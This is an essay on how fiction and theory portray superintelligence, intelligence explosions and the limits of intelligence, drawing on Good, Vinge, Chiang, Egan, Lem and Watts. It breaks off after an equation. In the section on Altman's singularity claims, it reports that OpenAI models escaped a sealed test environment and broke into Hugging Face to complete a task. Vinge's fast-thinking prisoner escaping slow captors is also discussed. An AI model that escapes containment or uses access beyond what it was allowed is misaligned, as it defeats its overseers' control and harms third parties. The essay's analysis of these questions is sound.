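# How Science Fiction Represents Superintelligence and Civilisational Risk

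## What do the stories and the debate mean by superintelligence and the singularity?

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. Since the nineteenth century, novelists and playwrights have imagined machines that overtake people. Mathematicians and computer scientists took up the idea around 1950, once electronic computers existed, and have argued ever since over whether it is possible and whether people would survive it. The two groups borrowed each other's examples, and Vernor Vinge, who gave the word "singularity" its current meaning, was both a mathematics professor and a novelist.

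### The basic terms

A machine would count as superintelligent if it could outdo the best physicists at physics, the best lawyers at law, and the best experts in nearly every other field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster falls well short of this standard.

*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity intend. A program that shortens a hospital's waiting list by deleting patients from it is badly aligned, even if it follows its instructions to the letter. Concern about alignment predates the term. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) thought that machines able to design better machines might bring either utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

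*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different goals give a capable agent the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. A machine built to prove theorems and a machine built to manage a fishery would both do better with more computing power, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. Neither machine has to hate people to pursue these subgoals. The Singularity Institute, a Californian research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attributed the danger to competition for the scarce resources that humans need to survive, and considered resentful robots to be science fiction. The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, likewise found that nearly all the careful accounts of AI risk describe machines as indifferent to people and reject the idea that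 they would be malevolent.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. An asteroid big enough to kill everyone on Earth poses one. *Civilisational risk* is the risk that a civilisation collapses for good, loses control of its future or dies out. A colony faces this risk if its air supply depends on machines that nobody alive can repair. The terms overlap, but in novels, one civilisation is often destroyed while others survive elsewhere, which is a civilisational catastrophe but not an existential one.

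### Butler, Čapek and Turing

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a local newspaper a letter called "Darwin among the Machines". It applied Darwin's theory of evolution, then less than four years old, to engines and clocks. Butler reasoned that machines vary, multiply with human help and improve much faster than animals, so people are breeding their own successors. He reworked the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have accepted the argument and destroyed nearly three centuries of inventions. It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this, but the mechanism he describes is clear. People keep whichever engines serve them best and depend on them more with each generation, so machines could succeed humans without being brilliant or wicked.

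In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (short for *Rossum's Universal Robots*), published in 1920 and first staged in 1921, a factory sells artificial workers made of synthetic living matter rather than metal, and the workers rise up and kill almost every human being. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, a study of AI in the popular imagination, calls it the first science fiction story of a machine uprising. The play also introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, the Slavonic word for forced labour, and Goode connects it with the industrial politics of its time. Čapek's robots are not superintelligent, and they win because they outnumber humans. Most people's picture of the danger, in which mistreated servants turn on their masters, is much closer to *R.U.R.* than to anything in the theoretical literature.

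Butler's version was the one that reached the theorists. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the computing pioneer Alan Turing (1951) pointed out that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and he referred his listeners to *Erewhon* for the idea. The article *Mocking AI Panic* notes that Butler and Turing both spoke of humans being "superseded". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another 1951 broadcast, in which Turing said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at the right moments, humans should still feel "greatly humbled" as a species.

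Turing took a conclusion from Butler's satire and gave a new reason for it. But neither Butler's engines nor the machines in Turing's talk design their own replacements.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good, who had worked with Turing on German naval codes during the war, added that step. The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and it takes him only a few sentences:

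1. An "ultraintelligent machine" is a machine that far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, as better machines designed better ones still, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

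The argument depends mainly on the fourth step. By definition, the machine is better than people at designing machines, but it may not be able to design one better than itself. The definition also does not specify how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. If every new machine brought half the improvement of the one before, the improvements would go on forever but never add up to more than twice the first. Good wrote "unquestionably" at this point and gave no further argument. His definition cannot settle whether self-improvement must accelerate, which is a dispute about the limits of intelligence.

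The argument also needs somebody to build the first machine, and Good did offer loose reasons to expect this. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he suggested that people would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably build one to match a human baby, and a small percentage more would produce a baby Newton. They would then educate it, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. By 1965 he had reduced this to one estimate, that if people could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence at all, it was "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would give ultraintelligence. Good presented these engineering cost estimates as guesses. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he would have bet against it.

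The proviso in the fifth step contains the whole alignment problem, and Good knew that it mattered. He opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine soon, but a few pages later he concedes that the human race might become redundant. He put the machine's value at a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world, and added that he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative.

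Good also found it curious that hardly anyone made the point outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He then considered a story he had read in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. This is a real objection to the fourth step, since the process stops if one machine declines to build the next. Good replied that the machine need not replace itself, because it could acquire new equipment bit by bit and improve "out of all recognition".

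### What Vinge added

*What is the Singularity?* (Vinge, 1993), better known by its original title, "The Coming Technological Singularity", quotes Good's passage at length but omits his remark about taking science fiction seriously, which is odd because Vinge was a novelist. Vinge agreed with Good about runaway growth in machine intelligence but changed much of the surrounding argument.

For one thing, he widened the ways in. Good had a single machine in mind. Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

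- computers that "wake up" and are superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that do the same together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

He suspected that amplifying people would be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems. The first three routes depend largely on computer hardware, and he expected the event between 2005 and 2030 because hardware was improving steadily.

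Vinge's larger addition was the claim that human models of the future would stop working once superhuman minds took over. He called that point the singularity. Animals adapt to problems, but mostly no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such experiments at far higher speed would be roughly as far ahead of people as people are of other animals. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann talking in the 1950s of "some essential singularity in the history of the race", but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress speeding up. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was essential to the singularity, because without it there would only be a glut of inventions that nobody had properly absorbed.

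Vinge drew some of his evidence from his own trade, science fiction. He reported that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their wildest material millions of years ahead, but now their careful extrapolations led to the unknowable within decades.

Vinge also attacked Good's proviso. An ultraintelligent machine would no more be a human tool, he wrote, than humans are the tools of rabbits. He imagined a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of theirs. The prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to escape. Vinge called a mind that is merely faster than a human's "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would differ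 in kind. A dog's mind run at enormous speed for a thousand subjective years, he suggested, might still produce no human insight. He did not expect laws to help either. He mentioned the fictional ban on thinking machines, quoting a phrase from Frank Herbert's *Dune*, but argued that the competitive advantage of automation is so great that a ban only ensures that somebody else develops them first.

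Vinge did not stick to his own claim that the old models fail. He went on to describe human extinction, and a world in which minds of roughly human ability are components of larger ones, though he admitted that he had only analogies to go on. A more modest claim holds up better, which is that detailed extrapolation breaks down but some rough expectations may survive. To his credit, Vinge also described what the world would look like if he were wrong. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and people would get a golden age of powerful gadgets but no runaway growth in intelligence.

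### The looser senses of "singularity"

Later writers have used "singularity" in several senses. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) treated "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for one chain of events. It is clearer to separate the terms. An intelligence explosion is a process in which machines design better machines, and the singularity is the point at which people can no longer foresee what comes next. Vinge's biological route could lead to a singularity without any machine designing another.

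Eden concluded that the careful accounts share three ingredients, superintelligence, acceleration and a sharp discontinuity, but describe two very different futures. In one, artificial minds threaten human existence. In the other, people merge with their technology and overcome disease and ageing. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) belongs with the second. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that Kurzweil expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045. Eden also complained about a film version, in which "singularity" simply means the robot war of *The Terminator*. Mental Floss' *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity* (2026) cites a broader dictionary definition, which requires only an acute change in human society and evolution caused by exponential improvements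 in computing.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, uses "singularity" more loosely than Vinge did. In June 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, he wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and that so far it was much less weird than one might expect. On a podcast released on 25 July 2026, he went further, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity." Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took him to mean that AI can now improve itself. Altman's singularity is gradual and begins while people are still in charge and daily life looks normal. He was confident that it would be "hugely positive", which is hard to reconcile with Vinge's sense of the word, in which nobody could be confident of that. Altman's description is closer to the period Vinge foresaw before the singularity, when the idea would loom larger until it became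 commonplace.

The academics Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter rejected the claim outright in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). Days before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed environment during an internal cyber-security test, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. According to Zahn, the models had identified Hugging Face as a likely source of material for completing the test. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. These models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. In the terms set out above, the incident was a failure of alignment by systems that are very good at breaking into computers, not evidence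 of superintelligence. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had decided in April not to release a model called Mythos because of the harm it could do to cyber-security across the internet, but by June it had made an equally powerful model available to some customers. The same month, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to let the federal government evaluate their products before a wider release.

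## How can a writer portray a mind greater than any reader's?

Vinge first encountered the singularity as a story he could not write, long before he had a name for it. In 1962, in his last year of high school, he wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he told his younger sister the plot, and she found it dull except for the part about a chimpanzee that gets the link first. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story, "Bookworm, Run!", and put off the "important" one with the human hero until he was famous. John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought "Bookworm, Run!"

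Vinge never wrote his important story about a mind greater than a human's, but he once tried something similar. Campbell's letter of rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, opens its entry *Vingean uncertainty* with Vinge's account of the letter, from his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. Vinge wrote that he had tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss".

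A logical argument supports Campbell. Suppose a character is a better physicist than anyone who has ever lived, and the author prints her best idea. Then the author must have had that idea, and is as good a physicist as she is. Arbital's general version of this argument, Vinge's Principle, is that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, because anyone who could would already be that smart.

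Writers have ways around the rule, and most fictional geniuses depend on them. An author can spend a month on a reply that the character makes in a second. A detective novelist can choose the murderer first and work backwards to the clues, which makes the detective look far cleverer than the novelist. But these tricks only produce a mind that thinks as people do, with more time or better luck. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" in his 1993 essay and remarked that many speculations about superintelligence seem to rest on it. Extra time does not help an author portray a mind with ideas that no human could have at any speed.

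"Bookworm, Run!" avoids the problem by starting with a chimpanzee rather than a human. Norman is linked to a computer that holds every secret of the United States government and the whole Library of Congress, which makes him something like a bright, frightened boy who packs his favourite books when he runs away. When he needs a password quickly, he gets a technical report on the mathematics of passwords instead, and screams. Any reader can follow a mind that has more facts than it can sort. The Alexandrian, a review site, credits these limitations with letting Vinge approach an incomprehensible subject indirectly.

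Vinge kept looking for ways around this problem. In 2003 he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that he liked stories of interstellar empires, but that such empires now seemed likely to belong to a time after humans, which was sad, "since the present-day audience and I are not post-human". One work-around is a disaster that sets technology back to a level the writer can describe. Another, which Vinge used in his own space operas, is to have laws of nature that make superhuman thought impossible in parts of the galaxy. He noticed other writers using similar devices, with superhuman minds that had not arrived yet or were "forcibly held offstage".

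### Leaving the event out

Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) never shows the singularity. The plot depends on "bobbles", spherical fields inside which no time passes, so a person can enter one and come out a thousand or a million years later. Some time in the twenty-third century, everybody outside the bobbles disappears, and the people inside miss it. Fifty million years later, a few hundred of them are trying to gather enough survivors to start the human race again when somebody murders one of their leaders, Marta Korolev. The killer arranges for her to be left outside when the rest of the group jumps forward, and she lives out her life alone on an empty Earth.

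Vinge's travellers entered their bobbles at different dates, and those who left a few decades later own far better equipment. The detective, who comes from about a century before the disappearance, is nearly helpless beside them, and by the last years a single person commands what The Alexandrian calls an entire economy. The reader sees progress accelerate from one departure to the next, but sees nothing after the last one. The characters disagree about what happened then. Some suspect an alien attack, others think humanity killed itself, and the man who left latest, who also missed the disappearance, thinks people grew into something greater.

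Writing about the people left behind is the technique most faithful to Vinge's own claim that the future beyond the singularity is opaque. It conveys how fast the singularity approaches and how bewildered those people are, and the reader never has to take a character's genius on trust. The academic and novelist Damien Broderick (2012) asks what "humanist fiction" could model if there were no more human history, and Vinge's answer in practice is to make a few stragglers his subject.

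This technique leaves the book with no information about the superhuman minds. An empty Earth looks the same whether its people ascended or something slaughtered them. That difference matters most to anyone interested in civilisational risk, but the technique works only if Vinge leaves it unresolved. The detective can solve the murder because the culprit is human and has human motives.

### Narrating from inside

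In *Vernor Vinge*, a Lightspeed magazine interview, Vinge describes a friend who worked in robotics and accepted all his predictions except that the future would be unintelligible. The friend said it would make sense "if you are riding the curve of increasing intelligence", and he intended to do so.

"Understand" (1991), by the American writer Ted Chiang, is narrated by Leon, whose intelligence grows far beyond the human level. He suffers brain damage when he nearly drowns under ice, and his doctors treat him with an experimental hormone that regrows nerve cells. The hormone repairs the damage and then makes him more intelligent. With further doses he outwits the CIA, designs a new language because the existing ones are too clumsy for his thoughts, and becomes able to watch the workings of his own mind. He then meets Reynolds, another patient whose intelligence has grown as much as his. Reynolds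 wants to save civilisation, while Leon cares mainly about the beauty of what he is discovering and considers ordinary people irrelevant. They fight, and Reynolds kills Leon by speaking a word that triggers a reaction he has secretly planted in Leon's mind.

Chiang changes the prose as the narrator changes. Leon begins in plain, everyday sentences. As the drug takes effect, his sentences become clipped and abstract, and he borrows more and more of his vocabulary from mathematics, music and computing. English seems to be failing him, as he himself reports. The reader gets some sense of what it might be like to outgrow one's own language, which narration from outside could not provide.

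But Chiang never states Leon's best ideas. Leon lists the properties of his new language without giving a sentence that a reader could learn, and he announces that he has grasped some huge pattern without explaining it. Even in the first person, Chiang has to describe the great thoughts from outside, by their size and their effect on Leon. A man who only felt brilliant could write many of the same sentences, so Chiang has Leon do things that other people can check, such as escaping professional pursuers. But these are the feats of an extremely clever fugitive, and they belong on the weak side of Vinge's line.

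The further into the future a story goes, the harder this becomes. Vinge thought that *Accelerando*, Charles Stross's novel of accelerating change from the 2010s to the 2070s, was probably the most courageous attempt to take a story into the singularity. In his Lightspeed interview, Vinge also recalled Stross saying that by the time the story reached the 2070s, he was no longer seriously claiming that the real thing would be like this.

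### Showing people who interpret the results

Chiang tried nearly the opposite method in "The Evolution of Human Science", a story of a few pages first published in the scientific journal *Nature* in 2000 as "Catching Crumbs from the Table". It takes the form of an editorial in a science journal. Gene therapy has produced "metahumans", who exchange their findings directly from mind to mind, and nobody has sent the journal any original research for twenty-five years. Human scientists have become interpreters of metahuman work. Some study translations of metahuman papers. Others take metahuman products apart to work out the principles behind them, with no hope of making rival ones, or point instruments at metahuman laboratories and try to guess what is happening inside.

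The story never shows a metahuman's thoughts. Chiang only has to write as a human editor who is a little defensive and trying to keep up morale, which he can easily do. The editor closes by reminding readers that the people who invented the technology behind the metahumans were no smarter than those readers are. The reminder is funny and rather sad, and it makes the gap in intelligence feel wider than Leon's announcements do.

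Chiang's version of the gap also differs from Vinge's. Vinge liked to say that Mark Twain, if brought to the twenty-first century, would catch up in a day or two, but that nobody could explain our world to a goldfish. Chiang's scientists fall somewhere between the two, since they understand some of what they study, late and with great effort. That seems at least as plausible as understanding nothing, because people, unlike goldfish, can read and test things.

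The editorial form hides the metahumans' motives as well as the risk. The metahumans leave ordinary people alive, let them keep their universities and don't mind being spied on. Chiang doesn't explain why beings so far ahead would treat humans so considerately. The story depends on this treatment because its editor has to survive to complain about his profession's loss of status.

### What a weak chess player can predict

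Chiang's interpreters assume that they can learn something about minds they cannot follow. Vinge sometimes denied this. In his 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he said that events after the singularity were "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", and that this made long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. If he is right, no story about such minds can contain even a rough forecast.

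Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagrees, and his argument starts with chess. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines watching Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. A weak player who tries to guess Kasparov's next move can only pick the best move he can see himself, and he would make the same guess for Mr. G. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't change which moves he expects, but it does change the result he expects. He can be quite confident that Kasparov will win even though he is very bad at predicting the moves.

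This combination is what "Vingean uncertainty" means. As an agent gets more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its next action and more sure of the outcome. Arbital shows with a thought experiment that this is different from plain ignorance. Take Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997:

1. At each turn, a weak player writes down a probability for every move that Deep Blue might make. If there are twenty legal moves and he has no idea, he can give each of them 5 per cent.
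2. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using exactly those probabilities.
3. The weak player's expectations about the next move are now identical for the two programs. His expectations about the game are not, since he should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a fair chance against RandomBlue.

The weak player should also react in opposite ways to a surprising move from the two programs. Deep Blue plays a move only if it rates that move above every alternative, so when it plays one that looked absurd to him, the move is most likely better than he realised, and he should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has probably picked a blunder at random.

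Someone reading *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a pinball is as hard to follow as Kasparov's play, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. The reader asked whether that makes gravity intelligent. Another reader replied that one could calculate that the ball will reach the bottom from the odds for every bounce, but the odds for each of Kasparov's moves aren't enough to predict that he will win without also knowing that he is trying to.

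A reader who knew control theory raised a second objection, that there is nothing strange here. We can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat set to 20°C without being able to predict when the heating will switch on. This seems right, and it shows that the forecast depends on knowing the setting. In Yudkowsky's own example, a passenger in an unfamiliar city can't predict any turn his friend will take on the way to the airport, but he is sure they will get there because he knows where his friend means to go and trusts him to know the roads.

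So people can make forecasts about a mind they cannot understand if they know what it wants and that it is good at getting it. With a superintelligence, the harder part is knowing what it wants. Its ability also needs some care to establish, because people trust Kasparov for his long record of wins, and a new kind of mind has no record.

Observers can infer something about a mind even when they don't know its goal. Arbital describes finding a huge alien machine of unknown purpose. Superconducting cables in it would suggest that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, whatever they wanted the electricity for. This inference again uses instrumental convergence, here to work out from a machine's parts what its builders wanted, and Chiang's scientists study metahuman products in much the same way. It supports a forecast that the builders will go on wanting energy, but it does not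 settle whether they will leave any for others.

The forecast also weakens when the agent can act outside the game. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might play, but does know that it won't reach out and upset the board. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face partly did the equivalent, pursuing a predictable aim by a route outside the test. An observer could rule out very little about the methods of a mind that could act anywhere in the world.

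The flatworm comparison is therefore too strong, though most of Vinge's argument still holds. People can say a fair amount about such a mind if they are told its aims. Those aims also determine whether people will survive it, which is what they would most like to know.

### Gods and clever humans

A common complaint about superintelligences in fiction is that they are all either gods or clever humans in disguise. Campbell gave the reason in his letter. An author who writes out a superintelligence's thoughts can only write human ones. Golem XIV, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem's lecturing computer, and the Minds that run the spaceships in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels address people in fluent, recognisably human prose. If the author withholds the thoughts and shows only their results, those results look like miracles because readers can't see what caused them. *Marooned in Realtime*, with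 its vanished population, can easily be read as a story about the Rapture. Vinge disliked that sort of reading, and told Blaschke that bringing the singularity into religion before it happened would just put "religious claims in new clothing".

The charge about gods is the more serious one, because a novelist decides who wins. RandomBlue's random moves would lose a real game, but in a novel the ending can make any arbitrary move look brilliant. Readers have learned to treat a baffling act by a superior mind as part of a plan, so a lazy writer can hide the lack of one.

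Giving the mind things it cannot do helps keep it from seeming like a god. The research group AI Impacts has worked through the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after twelve bounces. Nobody can measure the position more finely than that, and greater intelligence would not make up for the missing measurement. A fictional mind would need godlike powers to predict the thirtieth bounce, but great skill might be enough to keep the ball in play with the flippers.

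A better answer to the charge that fictional superintelligences are only clever humans in disguise is to accept it and argue that such minds would still be dangerous. Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner has no inhuman ideas, and he still escapes. If a human with more speed and a better memory is beyond control, a stranger and stronger mind would hardly be easier to control. Read this way, Leon is a low estimate of what a superintelligence could do.

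That defence covers only ability. The disguise also brings in human motives, which readers can easily mistake for part of the forecast. Leon dies because two proud men with incompatible ideals decide that they cannot coexist. This is a good reason for a duel in a short story, but it is not evidence that superhuman minds would fight each other.

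## What limits on intelligence do the stories propose, and do the arguments hold?

Good conceded that machine intelligence might have a limit. Some novelists have been more specific about what that limit might be, and in Vernor Vinge's fiction the laws of physics impose it.

### Vinge's Zones of Thought

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge divides the Milky Way into four regions, one outside another. A mind's location decides how intelligent it can be, and the rule covers brains and computers alike. From the centre outwards, the regions are:

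- **The Unthinking Depths**, around the galactic core, where only simple creatures and simple machines work. Minds fade gradually on the way in, according to EBSCO's summary of the novel. The reviewer attackofthebooks (2014) describes the result for a ship that strays there, which is that its crew become too stupid to fly it out.
- **The Slow Zone**, which contains Earth. Human-level thought is possible here, but true artificial intelligence is not, and nothing travels faster than light.
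- **The Beyond**, which allows both of those things. It still permits nothing that needs more than human intelligence, as Reactor's *The Net of a Million Lies* (2009) puts it.
- **The Transcend**, home of the Powers, minds so far above everyone else's that scholars in the Beyond call the study of them Applied Theology.

Machines lose their abilities as they move inwards. Fantasy Literature's *A Fire Upon the Deep by Vernor Vinge* notes that a starship that may have to enter the Slow Zone needs a second, slower engine. The boundaries can also shift. After human researchers wake a hostile Power in an old archive, nobody in the book outwits it by ordinary means. The heroes have to change the laws of nature around it, using a countermeasure that pushes the Slow Zone outwards over the Power and a great many innocent civilisations.

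Vinge offers no argument that the real galaxy works like this. matt.sh's *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* criticises him for never explaining the zones, and *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews* treats them as a plot device for keeping superintelligence out of most of the story. Atoms near the galactic centre give off the same pattern of light as atoms in a laboratory on Earth, which is strong evidence against physics that changes by region. Physics limits thinking everywhere, because signals cannot travel faster than light and computation produces heat. But nerve signals travel at around 100 metres a second, some three million times slower than light, so human brains are nowhere near the limit set by the speed of light.

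The zones are more interesting as a problem of knowledge. Vinge set *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) entirely inside the Slow Zone, and its characters don't know that zones exist. Their ancestors tried for thousands of years to build thinking machines and gave up, and the characters now list AI among the "Failed Dreams". They can't tell whether a law of nature prevented it or their ancestors were just unlucky. The limit doesn't make them safe either, because the villains infect people with a virus that turns them into obsessive specialists and use these slaves in place of the AI that nobody can build.

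### Lem's barriers

Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) sets no fixed ceiling on intelligence. Golem is an American military computer that outgrows its designers, finds their strategic thinking logically inconsistent, loses interest in war and lectures to scientists instead. In the lecture about itself, Golem explains that intelligence rises in levels separated by zones of silence. To cross a zone, a mind must rebuild the structure it thinks with, and it cannot work out beforehand whether it will emerge greater, emerge damaged or fail to emerge at all.

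Golem has paused at its current level so that it can still talk to people. Another machine, Honest Annie, has gone higher and no longer speaks to anyone. At the end of the book, Golem falls silent too. A critic quoted in Lem.pl's *Golem XIV* calls this an "inexplicable departure", and the humans never learn whether Golem rose higher or perished.

In the Polish study *Rozum wyzwolony*, Owczarek reads Lem's book as an example of a technological singularity and links it to Good and Vinge. The comparison is only partly right, because in Good's argument each machine builds a better one without interruption, whereas Lem's minds could stop at any barrier, perhaps permanently.

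There are two decent reasons to take the barriers seriously. First, engineers who improve a design by small steps often reach a point where every small change makes it worse, even though a very different design would be better. Second, Vinge's Principle applies to a mind's own future self. A mind about to rebuild itself as something smarter cannot predict exactly what it will do afterwards, so it has to take a risk.

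The crossing to a higher level of intelligence is much less risky for software than Lem allowed. A program can copy itself, let the copy attempt the crossing, and carry on unchanged if the copy fails. It would still need some way to tell whether the copy had become wiser or only stranger, and whether the copy still had the same goals.

### Egan's threshold

The Australian novelist Greg Egan doubts that there are higher levels of intelligence. In *Interview with Greg Egan*, on the blog Metamagician3000 (2009), he accepts that science since Copernicus has kept moving people away from the centre of things, but thinks this has a limit. He argues that humans have crossed a threshold that puts them "on an equal footing" with anything else that can reason abstractly.

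Egan models intelligence on *Turing completeness*. Given enough time and memory, a computer that can carry out a small set of basic operations can perform any calculation that any other computer can. Egan could therefore program his 1988 Amiga to do whatever his 2008 iMac did. By the same reasoning, aliens a billion years ahead of us might think faster and know far more, but a patient human with a very large notebook could eventually follow them. The physicist David Deutsch holds a similar view, that people are "universal explainers", which the podcast The Deep Dish contrasts with Chiang's "Understand".

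Egan's fiction mostly follows this view. *Schild's Ladder* (2002) assumes the equal footing. In *Diaspora* (1997), people who live as software think hundreds of times faster than people with bodies, but they reason in the same ways and can slow down for a conversation. One character who wants to talk to an utterly alien species makes a chain of altered copies of himself, each able to understand its neighbours.

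But Turing completeness is about calculation, and understanding may be something else. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding any of them. Someone working through a superintelligence's thoughts in a notebook could likewise write every symbol correctly and have no idea what they meant. The chain of copies in *Diaspora* has the same weakness, because a message can pass from one end to the other without any copy understanding both ends.

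A person with a notebook would also need a very long time to work through the machine's thought. If the machine performs a million billion simple steps each second and the person performs one, a single second of the machine's thought would take the person about 32 million years.

Egan acknowledges this in the interview, making an exception for "responding to external events", where speed clearly matters. That exception covers nearly everything that would make a rival mind dangerous, since any contest with it would require responding to events. In his story "Crystal Nights" (2008), a businessman breeds artificial creatures in an extremely fast computer to do physics for him, and they get so far ahead that they escape into a universe they have made. The Industrial Revolution also gave some societies overwhelming power over others without any change in human brains. Egan may therefore be right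 about the threshold, but a machine that has crossed it could still leave people helpless.

### Intelligence without consciousness in *Blindsight*

In *Blindsight* (2006), Peter Watts rejects a common but unstated assumption about the limits of intelligence, that a machine would need some inner life to be really clever. In the novel, a human crew meets an alien vessel that talks to them in fluent English. Their linguist concludes that it has learned the patterns of human speech from intercepted signals without understanding a word. The creatures on board are not conscious, yet they solve hard problems and can move in the instants when a human eye is jumping from one point to another and sees nothing. Watts suggests that self-awareness uses up resources and slows thinking down, and that humans may be unusual in having it.

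The title of Peter Watts's *Blindsight* refers to a real condition. Some patients with damage to the visual part of the brain report seeing nothing in part of their field of view, yet when an experimenter asks them to guess where an object is, they do much better than chance. Some vision evidently works without awareness. But these patients see worse than other people do, and they seldom act on what they "see" unless someone presses them to guess. This evidence falls far short of showing that an entire scientific mind could work without awareness. Deep Blue is a better example for Watts, since it beat Kasparov at chess and hardly anyone thinks it was conscious, but chess was its only skill.

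Writing Golem's lectures led Lem to a related conclusion, that a brain can exist apart from a personality, as he explains in *Lem at Amazon*, on Lem.pl. Golem regards acting out a character as a constraint on its mind. Lem doesn't go as far as Watts, because personality is different from experience.

If Watts is right, the common reassurance that computers will never be conscious is no reason to think they can't become superintelligent. Superintelligence, as defined earlier, depends on how well a mind thinks, not on what it feels.

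### Chiang's case against Good

Ted Chiang wrote a story about a man who rewrites his own mind, but he doesn't expect a computer to do the same. His 2021 *New Yorker* essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" compares Good's argument for an intelligence explosion with the medieval theologian Anselm's proof that God exists. Anselm defines God as the greatest conceivable being and then reasons that such a being must be real. Chiang thinks both men are trying to derive a fact about the world from a definition. He points out that biologists have mapped all of the roughly 300 nerve cells of a tiny worm and still cannot fully explain how it behaves, so it is a lot to assume that a mind could understand itself well enough to redesign itself.

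He also describes a compiler that really does improve itself. Compilers translate programmers' code into instructions a machine can run, and some produce much faster instructions than others.

1. A programmer writes a new compiler that produces fast programs, and translates it with an old, poor compiler. The new compiler does good work but runs slowly.
2. The new compiler translates its own code. This second version does the same good work and also runs fast.
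3. The second version translates the same code again. The third version is identical to the second, and the improvement is over.

The compiler example shows that applying a program to itself doesn't guarantee endless progress. It is less convincing against Good's argument, because his machine would write new designs, while a compiler only translates the design it is given.

Chiang's main point is that no genius builds science alone. People inherit numerals, instruments and methods from earlier generations, and civilisation as a whole improves its own ability to think. Salvaggio (2026) raises a similar question in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* by asking what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. An AI company includes staff, data centres and a great deal of borrowed human knowledge as well as a model.

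This fairly describes how discovery has worked so far, and it counts against a machine working alone. But software is easy to copy, so a company with one program that can do a researcher's job could run thousands of copies and let them share results. The copies might all have the same blind spots, and they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

### What the equation shows

Good and Chiang disagree about how much each gain in intelligence helps with the next one. A single equation makes the disagreement exact:

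dI/dt = kI^a

Here, I is the level of intelligence, t is time, k sets the overall pace, and a measures how strongly existing intelligence speeds up further improvement. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes two opposing effects, diminishing returns, which slow research down, and self-improvement, which speeds it up. The exponent a shows which effect is stronger.

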